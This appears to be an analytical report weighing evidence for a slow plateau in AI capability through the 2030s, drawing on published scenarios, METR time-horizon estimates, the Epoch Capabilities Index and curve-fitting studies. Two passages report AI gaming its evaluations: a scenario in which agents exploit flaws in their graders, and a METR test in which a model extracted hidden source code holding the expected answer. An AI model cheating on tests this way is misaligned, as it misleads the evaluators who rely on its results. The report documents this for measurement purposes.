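# Evidence for and against a slow plateau in AI capability progress through the 2030s

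## What a slow plateau would mean

A slow plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a long period in which AI systems gain little ability and still need frequent human supervision. In the 2030s, this would mean that AI remained a set of useful tools for drafting, coding and looking things up under a person's direction, and did not come to run whole projects alone. The OECD, the UK government and a European think tank have each published a scenario of roughly this kind since mid-2025. Their definitions differ slightly, so evidence that rules out one kind of plateau may not rule out another.

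### How current systems work

The leading systems are deep-learning models, which contain a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it, comparing its output with the output they wanted, and adjusting the parameters slightly. In the first stage, pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Engineers measure the calculation this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the compute used for the most advanced models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Performance rose predictably with compute. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, although they only describe patterns in past data.

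A later stage of training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Since 2024 developers have used it heavily to make models reason step by step before they answer, which also requires more compute each time someone uses the model. According to Hobbs and colleagues, gains from this kind of training appear to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pretraining. Much of the argument about a plateau depends on whether this is true.

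A model by itself only produces output such as text. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model writes an instruction, such as to open a web page or run a test. The software carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or fails. Autonomy is how much of that loop runs without a person stepping in to steer, correct or approve. The model's information about the job must fit in its context window, a working memory that in some systems holds about eight novels' worth of text. Once the window overflows or the session closes, the information is lost unless the agent saved notes elsewhere. The model's parameters generally stay fixed during use, so an agent that does the same job two hundred times does not improve at it as a new employee would.

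Researchers measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. As models approach a benchmark's maximum score, their scores level off even if their abilities are still improving. The research organisation METR therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take.

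The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. Hobbs and colleagues describe a stricter version, which requires human-level performance on all nine of the OECD's capability indicators, including physical manipulation and robotics. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could meet the UK definition of AGI and still change society little for years if people let it act only with their approval.

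### Four kinds of plateau

In the simplest case, capability itself stops growing. The best scores on new and difficult tests would level off, time horizons would stop lengthening at every success rate, and both would stay flat across several generations of models. Hobbs and colleagues offer the speed of passenger aircraft as a historical parallel. It rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the sound barrier. Falling prices would not be evidence against this kind of plateau, because small models could keep catching up with large ones for years after the large ones had stopped improving.

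AI agents can also become more capable without becoming more reliable. An agent that completes 60% of a benchmark's tasks might succeed at the same 60% every time, or it might have a 60% chance of succeeding at any given task. A manager can learn which tasks to delegate in the first case, but has to check everything in the second. In this kind of plateau, the time horizon at 50% success would lengthen while the horizons at 80% and 99% barely changed, and each job would need as many corrections as before.

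*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives some evidence of such a gap. It compares extrapolations of METR's benchmark trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. But real research is messier than a benchmark, so part of the gap may come from harder tasks rather than inconsistency on the same tasks.

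A third possibility is that people keep supervising AI even though it could do more alone. Experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted called the level of human involvement a design choice as well as a technical matter. Two of the UK government's scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", assume AI that can automate most of what a remote worker does. In the first, social, legal and practical considerations keep humans in the loop for most tasks, while in the second, economic pressure pushes them out. Low autonomy in usage records could reflect either this kind of plateau or unreliable AI. Data on how often reviewers find something to fix would help distinguish the two. If reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged and the number of required approvals still does not fall, autonomy is limited by people's choices rather than the AI's reliability.

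Finally, developers or governments may slow progress on purpose. Training runs would shrink or releases would come further apart even though chips and money remained available, and the change would coincide with a law, a treaty or a company's announcement. In the "Diplomacy" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, a major AI incident in 2028 sharply slows the growth of training compute. In one of its two endings, competition returns and the world drifts back towards scaling. A vote or a broken agreement can end a deliberate slowdown, and AI capability could then rise quickly because hardware and ideas had accumulated in the meantime.

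In a slow plateau in the full sense, AI ability grows little and people supervise agents frequently. Both would happen if ability stalled while agents still needed a lot of help. If people instead supervised agents frequently by choice, AI would look like a mere tool while its ability kept growing, and a change in rules or habits could end that supervision within a few years.

### The published scenarios

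Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, used evidence up to October 2025 and sorted the possibilities for 2030 into four classes: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, including "Plateau". The UK government's nearest equivalent is "Slow Burn", one of five scenarios it published in June 2026. None of the three teams attached probabilities.

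For 2030, or 2029 in the case of "Plateau", they describe AI as follows.

| Scenario | Autonomy | Memory | Errors | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Short, clearly scoped tasks | Notes and a large context window; no robust learning of new skills | Hallucinations (confident false statements) persist; agents lose coherence on long tasks | People write detailed prompts, supply context and review the work |
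| Progress Slows | Tasks that take a person hours to days | Stores and retrieves key facts; weak at learning new skills | Occasional hallucinations; reliability often close to a person's | People scope tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Digital projects of about a month | Approximates learning on the job through stored facts and regular retraining | High reliability in digital work, weaker in physical and social settings | People set direction and bounds |
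| Progress Accelerates | Digital work of any length | Learns continually | Very high reliability | AI pursues broad goals and works with people where necessary |
| Plateau | Useful specialised agents; general ones remain elusive | Agents lose track during lengthy workflows | Basic mistakes; agents exploit flaws in automatic grading | People treat AI as a tool; doctors cross-check its advice |
| Slow Burn | Matches a competent assistant on well-scoped tasks | Basic learning during use; poor retention of new skills | Fewer than in 2026, but not rare enough to leave agents alone | Intermittent intervention; organisations often limit access and autonomy |

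The OECD paper also quantifies its classes using METR's time horizon at 50% success. "Progress Stalls" assumes that the horizon doubles once from its 2025 level and then stops. That gives a 2030 horizon of 4 hours for software tasks but only about 3 minutes for general computer use. In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer, and the software horizon reaches 2 days. It reaches 24 days at a constant pace and more than a month if each doubling comes 10% faster.

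The scenarios also differ in what causes the slowdown. In "Plateau" developers run out of high-quality text, synthetic data proves a poor substitute, and reinforcement learning produces agents that fool their graders; then investors lose patience. In "Slow Burn" the causes are compute constraints, the limits of current model designs and a shortage of data on specialised work, while public opposition and legal liability hold back use. Its AI is also much stronger, outperforming experts in software engineering and cybersecurity and writing nearly all code. The Government Office for Science gave "Slow Burn" the lowest score on its capability scale, 1 out of 5, but notes that even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The scenario describes a slowdown after further growth, so it is a misreading to cite it as official support for AI stopping at its current level.

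### The dated predictions so far

"Progress Stalls" has fared worst. Its figure for software tasks in 2030 was 4 hours at a 50% success rate. The Government Office for Science records that METR's estimate had already reached about 12 hours at the same success rate by February 2026, the month the paper appeared. Progress could still stall, but it would have to do so at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described.

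"Plateau" contains more claims that can be checked. Özcan and colleagues settled its content in April 2025 and wrote it to aid planning, so a miss shows which assumptions events have departed from, rather than a failure of forecasting. In the scenario, funding for large data centres becomes harder to secure by early 2026, and an "investment drought" sets in by the end of the year. The drought had not begun on schedule. 24tv.ua's *Отчет Стэнфорда*, a news summary of Stanford University's annual AI report, puts corporate investment in AI in 2025 at $581.7 billion, more than double the year before.

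The slow progress on general agents that the scenario describes did not happen either, at least on benchmarks. By March 2026 the best agents completed 66% of the computer tasks in one test, up from 12% eighteen months earlier and only a few points below people. The scenario was more accurate about how uneven AI abilities would be. It describes models that excel at mathematics and code but struggle with elementary physics, and the Stanford figures show similar unevenness. Models that achieve gold-medal results on olympiad problems read an analogue clock correctly about half the time, and robots complete about 12% of household tasks.

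Its central prediction is that by late 2026 progress in capabilities has "further plateaued". But METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, concluded from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Ten days earlier, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered a gloomier study from Stanford's long-running AI100 project, according to which scaling is hitting limits and AI "is not yet paying its way".

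These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR measured what models can do, while the AI100 judgement concerns one way of improving them and the money it brings in. Making models larger can yield smaller gains while reinforcement learning and better methods keep improving their capabilities, which is roughly how Hobbs and colleagues describe progress in 2024 and 2025. So there is some support for the mechanism behind "Plateau", although capability progress had not yet plateaued.

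In 2027, the scenario's fictional leading company stakes everything on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In one ending, the run yields modest gains and AI shares crash. In the other, it produces an agent that works consistently over much longer tasks, so progress has hardly plateaued.

"Slow Burn" cannot be proven wrong yet, because it places a market correction in 2028 and a slowdown in progress only after that year. But the abilities it describes for 2030 may arrive early. They include completing jobs in software and similar fields that take an experienced person days. The Government Office for Science itself reports early signs that METR's time horizon could reach weeks, though it rightly warns that this measure covers a narrow range of tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere.

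### Why 2030 is too early to stop

The OECD classes end in mid-2030, as does the outlook in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026). In *The future of AI*, the web edition of a study by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the "Plateau" scenario ends in 2029, and only the fastest scenario, "Take-off", runs into the 2030s. A slow plateau through the 2030s is therefore a claim about a decade that these documents mostly do not cover, and extending their assumptions into that decade does not necessarily produce a plateau.

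In the OECD's "Progress Slows" scenario, ability would grow slowly by recent standards, but over the decade it would still change what an agent could do alone. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes seven months, METR's long-run figure, and each later doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. Eight doublings would then take 7 × (1.3⁸ − 1) / 0.3 months, or just under fourteen years, compared with less than five years at a constant seven months. Starting from late 2025, the slowing trend would reach software projects of several weeks by about 2040, while "Progress Continues" reaches them in 2030. Of the four OECD classes, only a stall lasting ten years would keep ability flat.

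The UK government attaches a short "Outlook to 2040" to each scenario. The outlook for "Slow Burn" leaves open two possibilities. If the obstacles to adoption persist, AI's economic legacy might stay as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s. Or developers, forced to abandon their old approach, might find new model designs that depend less on scale, and institutions that had grown used to slow progress would be unprepared.

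The harder problem for anyone predicting a flat decade is explaining why its causes would last. A shortage of money is a weak candidate, since financial downturns are short in the scenarios themselves. In the ending of "Plateau" where AI shares crash in 2027, investors begin to return during 2028. In "Slow Burn", the market has mostly recovered from its 2028 correction by 2030. A plateau lasting through the 2030s needs a more durable cause. This could be a technical limit that no new method gets around, a human decision that holds for years despite commercial pressure to reverse it, or a physical limit such as electricity supply, which could begin to restrain training runs around 2030 according to estimates that Hobbs and colleagues cite.

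## The trend in task length and whether it is bending

A plateau in the 2030s would first appear as a bend in a measured trend. The longest such record is METR's series of time horizons, which begins with GPT-2 from 2019. The series rose until spring 2026, faster in the later part than in the early part. Since then, METR's tasks have been too short to measure the best models properly, so evidence about the rest of 2026 must come mostly from other sources.

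### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) covers 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second. One 56-minute task was to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally got the same instructions as the AI agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Its researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable times.

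Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score into a success or a failure, using human performance as the bar. For each agent it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86 if the logarithms are natural. With that β, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 3.2 hours, 50% of those that take 16 hours and 20% of those that take 80 hours.

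METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. In the original study, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this slope than in any single model's time horizon. If the suite's tasks are easy for AI given their length, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the slope will hardly change.

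A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete, according to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human time is that of a newcomer, such as a freelancer seeing the project for the first time. Someone who already knew the code would often need much less.

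### The pace since 2019

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It did not re-estimate any models from before 2023, so its figure for the whole period combines old estimates for those models with new ones for later models.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
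|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Recent doubling times are shorter on both sets of tasks, but some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite made the trend steeper by lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. On the original tasks, the intervals for the whole period and for the period since 2023 overlap heavily. The table is therefore much stronger evidence that growth had not slowed by the end of 2025 than that it had sped up.

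A mistake in the fitting also made growth look slightly too fast. METR's software penalised steep success curves, which tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, according to a METR research note from March 2026. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March, after publishing the doubling times above.

Noise is a larger problem in detecting a bend. In January 2026 METR said that its estimate of a single model's time horizon is usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for the newest models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique, accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that noise hides any shorter-term change. If progress stopped completely, a trend line that doubles every 4.3 months would take just over four months to reach twice the horizon of new models, and it would probably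 take most of a year to be confident that they had fallen below the trend.

### Where the measurements run out

METR's 12-hour estimate from February 2026 was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

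To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for it. The longest tasks in the suite take a person about 30 hours. With the β above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still complete 37% of those, so METR has data for only the upper part of the curve and has to extrapolate the rest. The suite also has only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of them. In February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated".

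In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, objected to the alarm that followed the Mythos result. He noted that the suite runs out of hard enough tasks only if the standard is 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about that, and reliability could plateau unnoticed while the 50% line keeps rising, but his point does not change how steep the 50% line is.

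In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (5 to 40). The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when those attempts were discarded, and to more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based this judgement partly on the long-term trend, so the judgement cannot also be used to test that trend.

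METR has since tried a measure with no fixed ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The six AI models tested scored between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. This improvement is in the expected direction, but one contest with six models is too little data to estimate a growth rate.

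### From 16 hours to a year of work

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. The table starts from 16 hours in spring 2026 and uses a constant doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date reached | Doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months (pace since 2023) | 2.5 years | autumn 2028 | 28 |
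| 7 months (whole period) | 4 years | spring 2030 | 17 |
| 24 months | 14 years | 2040 | 5 |
| 10 years | 70 years | 2090s | 1 |

Even if the doubling time rose from the recent 4.3 months to 24 months, the horizon would still grow 32-fold over ten years, which is slow by 2026 standards but not flat. For the horizon to double only once in the 2030s, the doubling time would have to rise to ten years, about 28 times the recent figure. The slowdown would also have to start soon, because another four years at the recent pace would take the horizon past a decade of human work by around 2030.

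The starting horizon matters less. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the time in the table's fast row rises from 2.5 years to 2.8. If it was 55 hours, the time falls to 1.9 years. A tenfold error in the starting horizon would shift the date by only 14 months at the recent pace and 23 months at the slower one.

However, these horizons are for tidy software tasks at 50% success. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on looking at a screen. If those horizons grow at the same rate, visual work could trail software by five to seven doublings, or about three to four years at seven months per doubling. If they grow more slowly, AI could keep improving quickly at software while much of the economy saw something close to a plateau.

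The table also treats every doubling as equally hard, which has not been true in the past. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models. METR's formula has difficulty rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the curve from the data, and their version predicted results on unseen tasks better. Their curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was on average barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took far less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

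Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results is evidence against attributing part of the fast growth after 2023 to this easy stretch. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, the abilities tracked METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they question whether the relationship between time and difficulty will hold for longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, where it has not been measured, the relationship could turn flat again, which would make horizons leap with little real progress, or it could turn steep, which would make a healthy rate of improvement look like a stall. The last six of the seven doublings in the table lie in that unmeasured range.

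### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second series avoids some of these problems. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that psychologists developed for exams. If two students sit different exams and a third sits both, the third student's results show which exam was harder, so the first two students can be put on one scale. Epoch gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a slope a, then finds the values that best reproduce the known scores as σ(a(θ − b)). A test that every model passes does little to distinguish the best models, but Epoch adds harder tests that do.

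Epoch set its scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, so points don't translate directly into hours of work. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. Analysts have used such conversions to estimate horizons too long for METR's tasks to measure. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours arrived at 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. These estimates assume that the past relationship between scores and horizons still holds in a range where only the scores have been measured.

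According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step. Its data show no slowdown up to June 2026. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. A leading model's score is uncertain by about three points either way, which is less than three months of progress, so a stall should show up here sooner than in METR's series.

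These figures do not show a further acceleration within the reasoning era either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi reports that METR found progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, but notes that the speedup is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

The index also contains a false plateau. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called this a record run at the top. In February 2024, a plot of the best score would have been nearly flat, with large margins of error on each point. Over the next twelve months, the record rose by about 16 points.

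### Epoch's search for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more formally whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

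A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted later models. It fitted the curves to the early data, measured their errors on models from the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, the evidence clearly favoured acceleration over a single straight line. The best overall description was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

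WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained them for such conditions. Only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which also makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate cover mainly mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, so other abilities may not have sped up.

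None of Epoch's eight curves levels off towards a ceiling. Two could in principle fit a slowdown (separate lines for reasoning and other models, and a straight line with one break), but the other six can only show steady or accelerating growth. The study is good evidence that a slowdown had not already begun by early 2026, because a slowdown should have made the accelerating curves predict worse than the straight line. It was not designed to test whether progress will level off later.

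### The curves that flattened too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's task-length estimates for 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. METR had said that any inflection lay far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

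Their sigmoid matched the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the sigmoid, as they acknowledge, because they fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, missing a two-second horizon by a factor of ten adds almost nothing to the total error, so the models of 2019 to 2023 barely influence the sigmoid, which in effect describes a handful of recent models.

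It also implied a low ceiling of about three and a half hours. A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its maximum at its inflection, and METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR put it at 289 minutes on the original tasks, though with a very wide interval. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 accounts for part of that jump, but the new tasks had raised GPT-5's estimate by only about half, and Opus 4.6's estimate was more than three times the ceiling.

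Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses this episode as its main example. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but he objects that forecasters keep placing the bend at the time of their forecast. Official forecasters repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off, but it continued. The United Nations repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would slow, but they often did not.

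That disposes of the simple sigmoid, but Ge and colleagues had a second model which is more interesting and has had no comparable test. It multiplies two abilities together, the base ability of a language model and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, scaling up models drove the early growth, and reasoning arrived just as this faded and kept the overall curve rising. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several staggered sigmoids keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection, though at a falling rate as each one levels off, and that the product then flattens.

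Epoch's two separate lines fit this story fairly well, since Epoch also ties the faster growth to a single innovation. But the theorem takes the number of innovations as given. If there are only two, progress stops soon after reasoning matures, but it continues if a third is on the way. METR's data don't show how many there will be, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology. They present their work as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

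The timing also made the two curves hard to tell apart. This model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then fall below it, but by July METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models. In November, Kinniment and colleagues judged that research-related abilities were still rising rapidly, which counts against a plateau in the second half of the year. They did not give the precise time horizons needed to determine which curve was right.

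### Why the start of an S-curve does not reveal its ceiling

The sigmoid is h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection. Long before t₀, it is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt). The early data therefore determine r and the product K × e^(−rt₀), but not K and t₀ separately. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a ceiling ten times higher produces practically the same early curve if the inflection comes just 14 months later.

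METR declines to fit a sigmoid because tiny changes in the data could change the estimated ceiling enormously. Suppose that pure exponential growth would have put the best model at 16 hours. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would put it at 14.5 hours, and one with a ceiling of 1,600 hours would put it at 15.8. Both differences are far smaller than METR's error of a factor of two. The growth rate is not much better for detecting a ceiling. A tenth of the way to the ceiling, growth is a tenth slower than at the start, which would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 146, still within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days.

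The same arithmetic counts against confident extrapolation. If task length levelled off at a month of human work, AI would remain well short of running year-long projects, but METR's record up to spring 2026 would look much the same as if there were no ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four curves to METR's results up to December 2025: one exponential, two faster than exponential and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. A METR researcher objected that older models might help distinguish between the curves, so Moss added models going back to 2019, and the scores remained close.

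The forecasts differed widely, almost entirely because of the assumed shape of the curve rather than the measurements. Moss asked when the horizon would reach 125 years of human work, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. According to Moss's summary, the exponential gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033, and one of the faster curves gave July 2028 to March 2032. The curve that levels off almost never reached even one month.

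Alexander responds to this kind of ignorance with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under one version of the rule, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *x* / (*x* + *a*) chance of ending within the next *x* years. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote, and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two more years. He thinks anyone who expects it to end sooner than the rule suggests should explain what will stop it.

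That is a reasonable demand, but the rule gives more support to a plateau than the essay's title suggests. The same formula gives a 36% chance that the trend ends within four years, by about 2030. The result also depends on the start date chosen. The faster growth that came with reasoning models was only about a year and a half old in spring 2026, and the formula gives it a better than even chance of ending within two years.

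The time horizon could keep growing even if the fast trend ended. If ECI growth returned to 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, Naam's rule of thumb would imply that the time horizon doubles about every ten months. The seven doublings needed to reach a horizon of a full working year would then take just under six years, until early 2032.

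## Reliability over long tasks

An agent fails half of the tasks at its 50% time horizon. Whether people can let agents work unsupervised depends on their time horizons at success rates of 80%, 99% and higher, for which there is much less evidence.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. In general, an agent with success rate p per step completes n steps with probability pⁿ. That probability drops to one half after 69 steps at 99% and after 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the agent complete jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate, even though the improvement is hardly noticeable on single steps.

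The calculation assumes that errors are independent of each other and that nobody corrects them. If the agent finds and repairs half its mistakes, its chance of completing the 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%. An agent that can recognise a failed step and gets one fresh try at it fails at only one step in 10,000, and completes all 100 steps 99% of the time. Retrying the whole job five times, with a 37% chance each time, gives a 90% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, although someone or something then has to identify the successful one.

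Retries help much less when the agent fails for the same reason each time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which was close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate to about two thirds. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would raise the rate to 97%. Self-checking has a similar weakness, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding.

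Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes, though. When Kwa and colleagues compared failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a later model, the later one was much more likely to change course instead of repeating an action that had just failed.

### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord turned the simple version of this argument into a formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

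S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

On this model, if the 50% horizon is h, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about one seventh and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it.

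Ord found that the formula fit METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents rarely recover from failing one. People seemed to do better on long tasks than the formula predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours (Ord's paper gives 6%, apparently by mistake). Their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, but Ord pointed out that combining strong and weak testers in one curve would also flatten it.

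### The formula against newer models

The table compares the formula with METR's estimates. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 come from METR's original tasks, and the others come from the expanded set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
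| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min |

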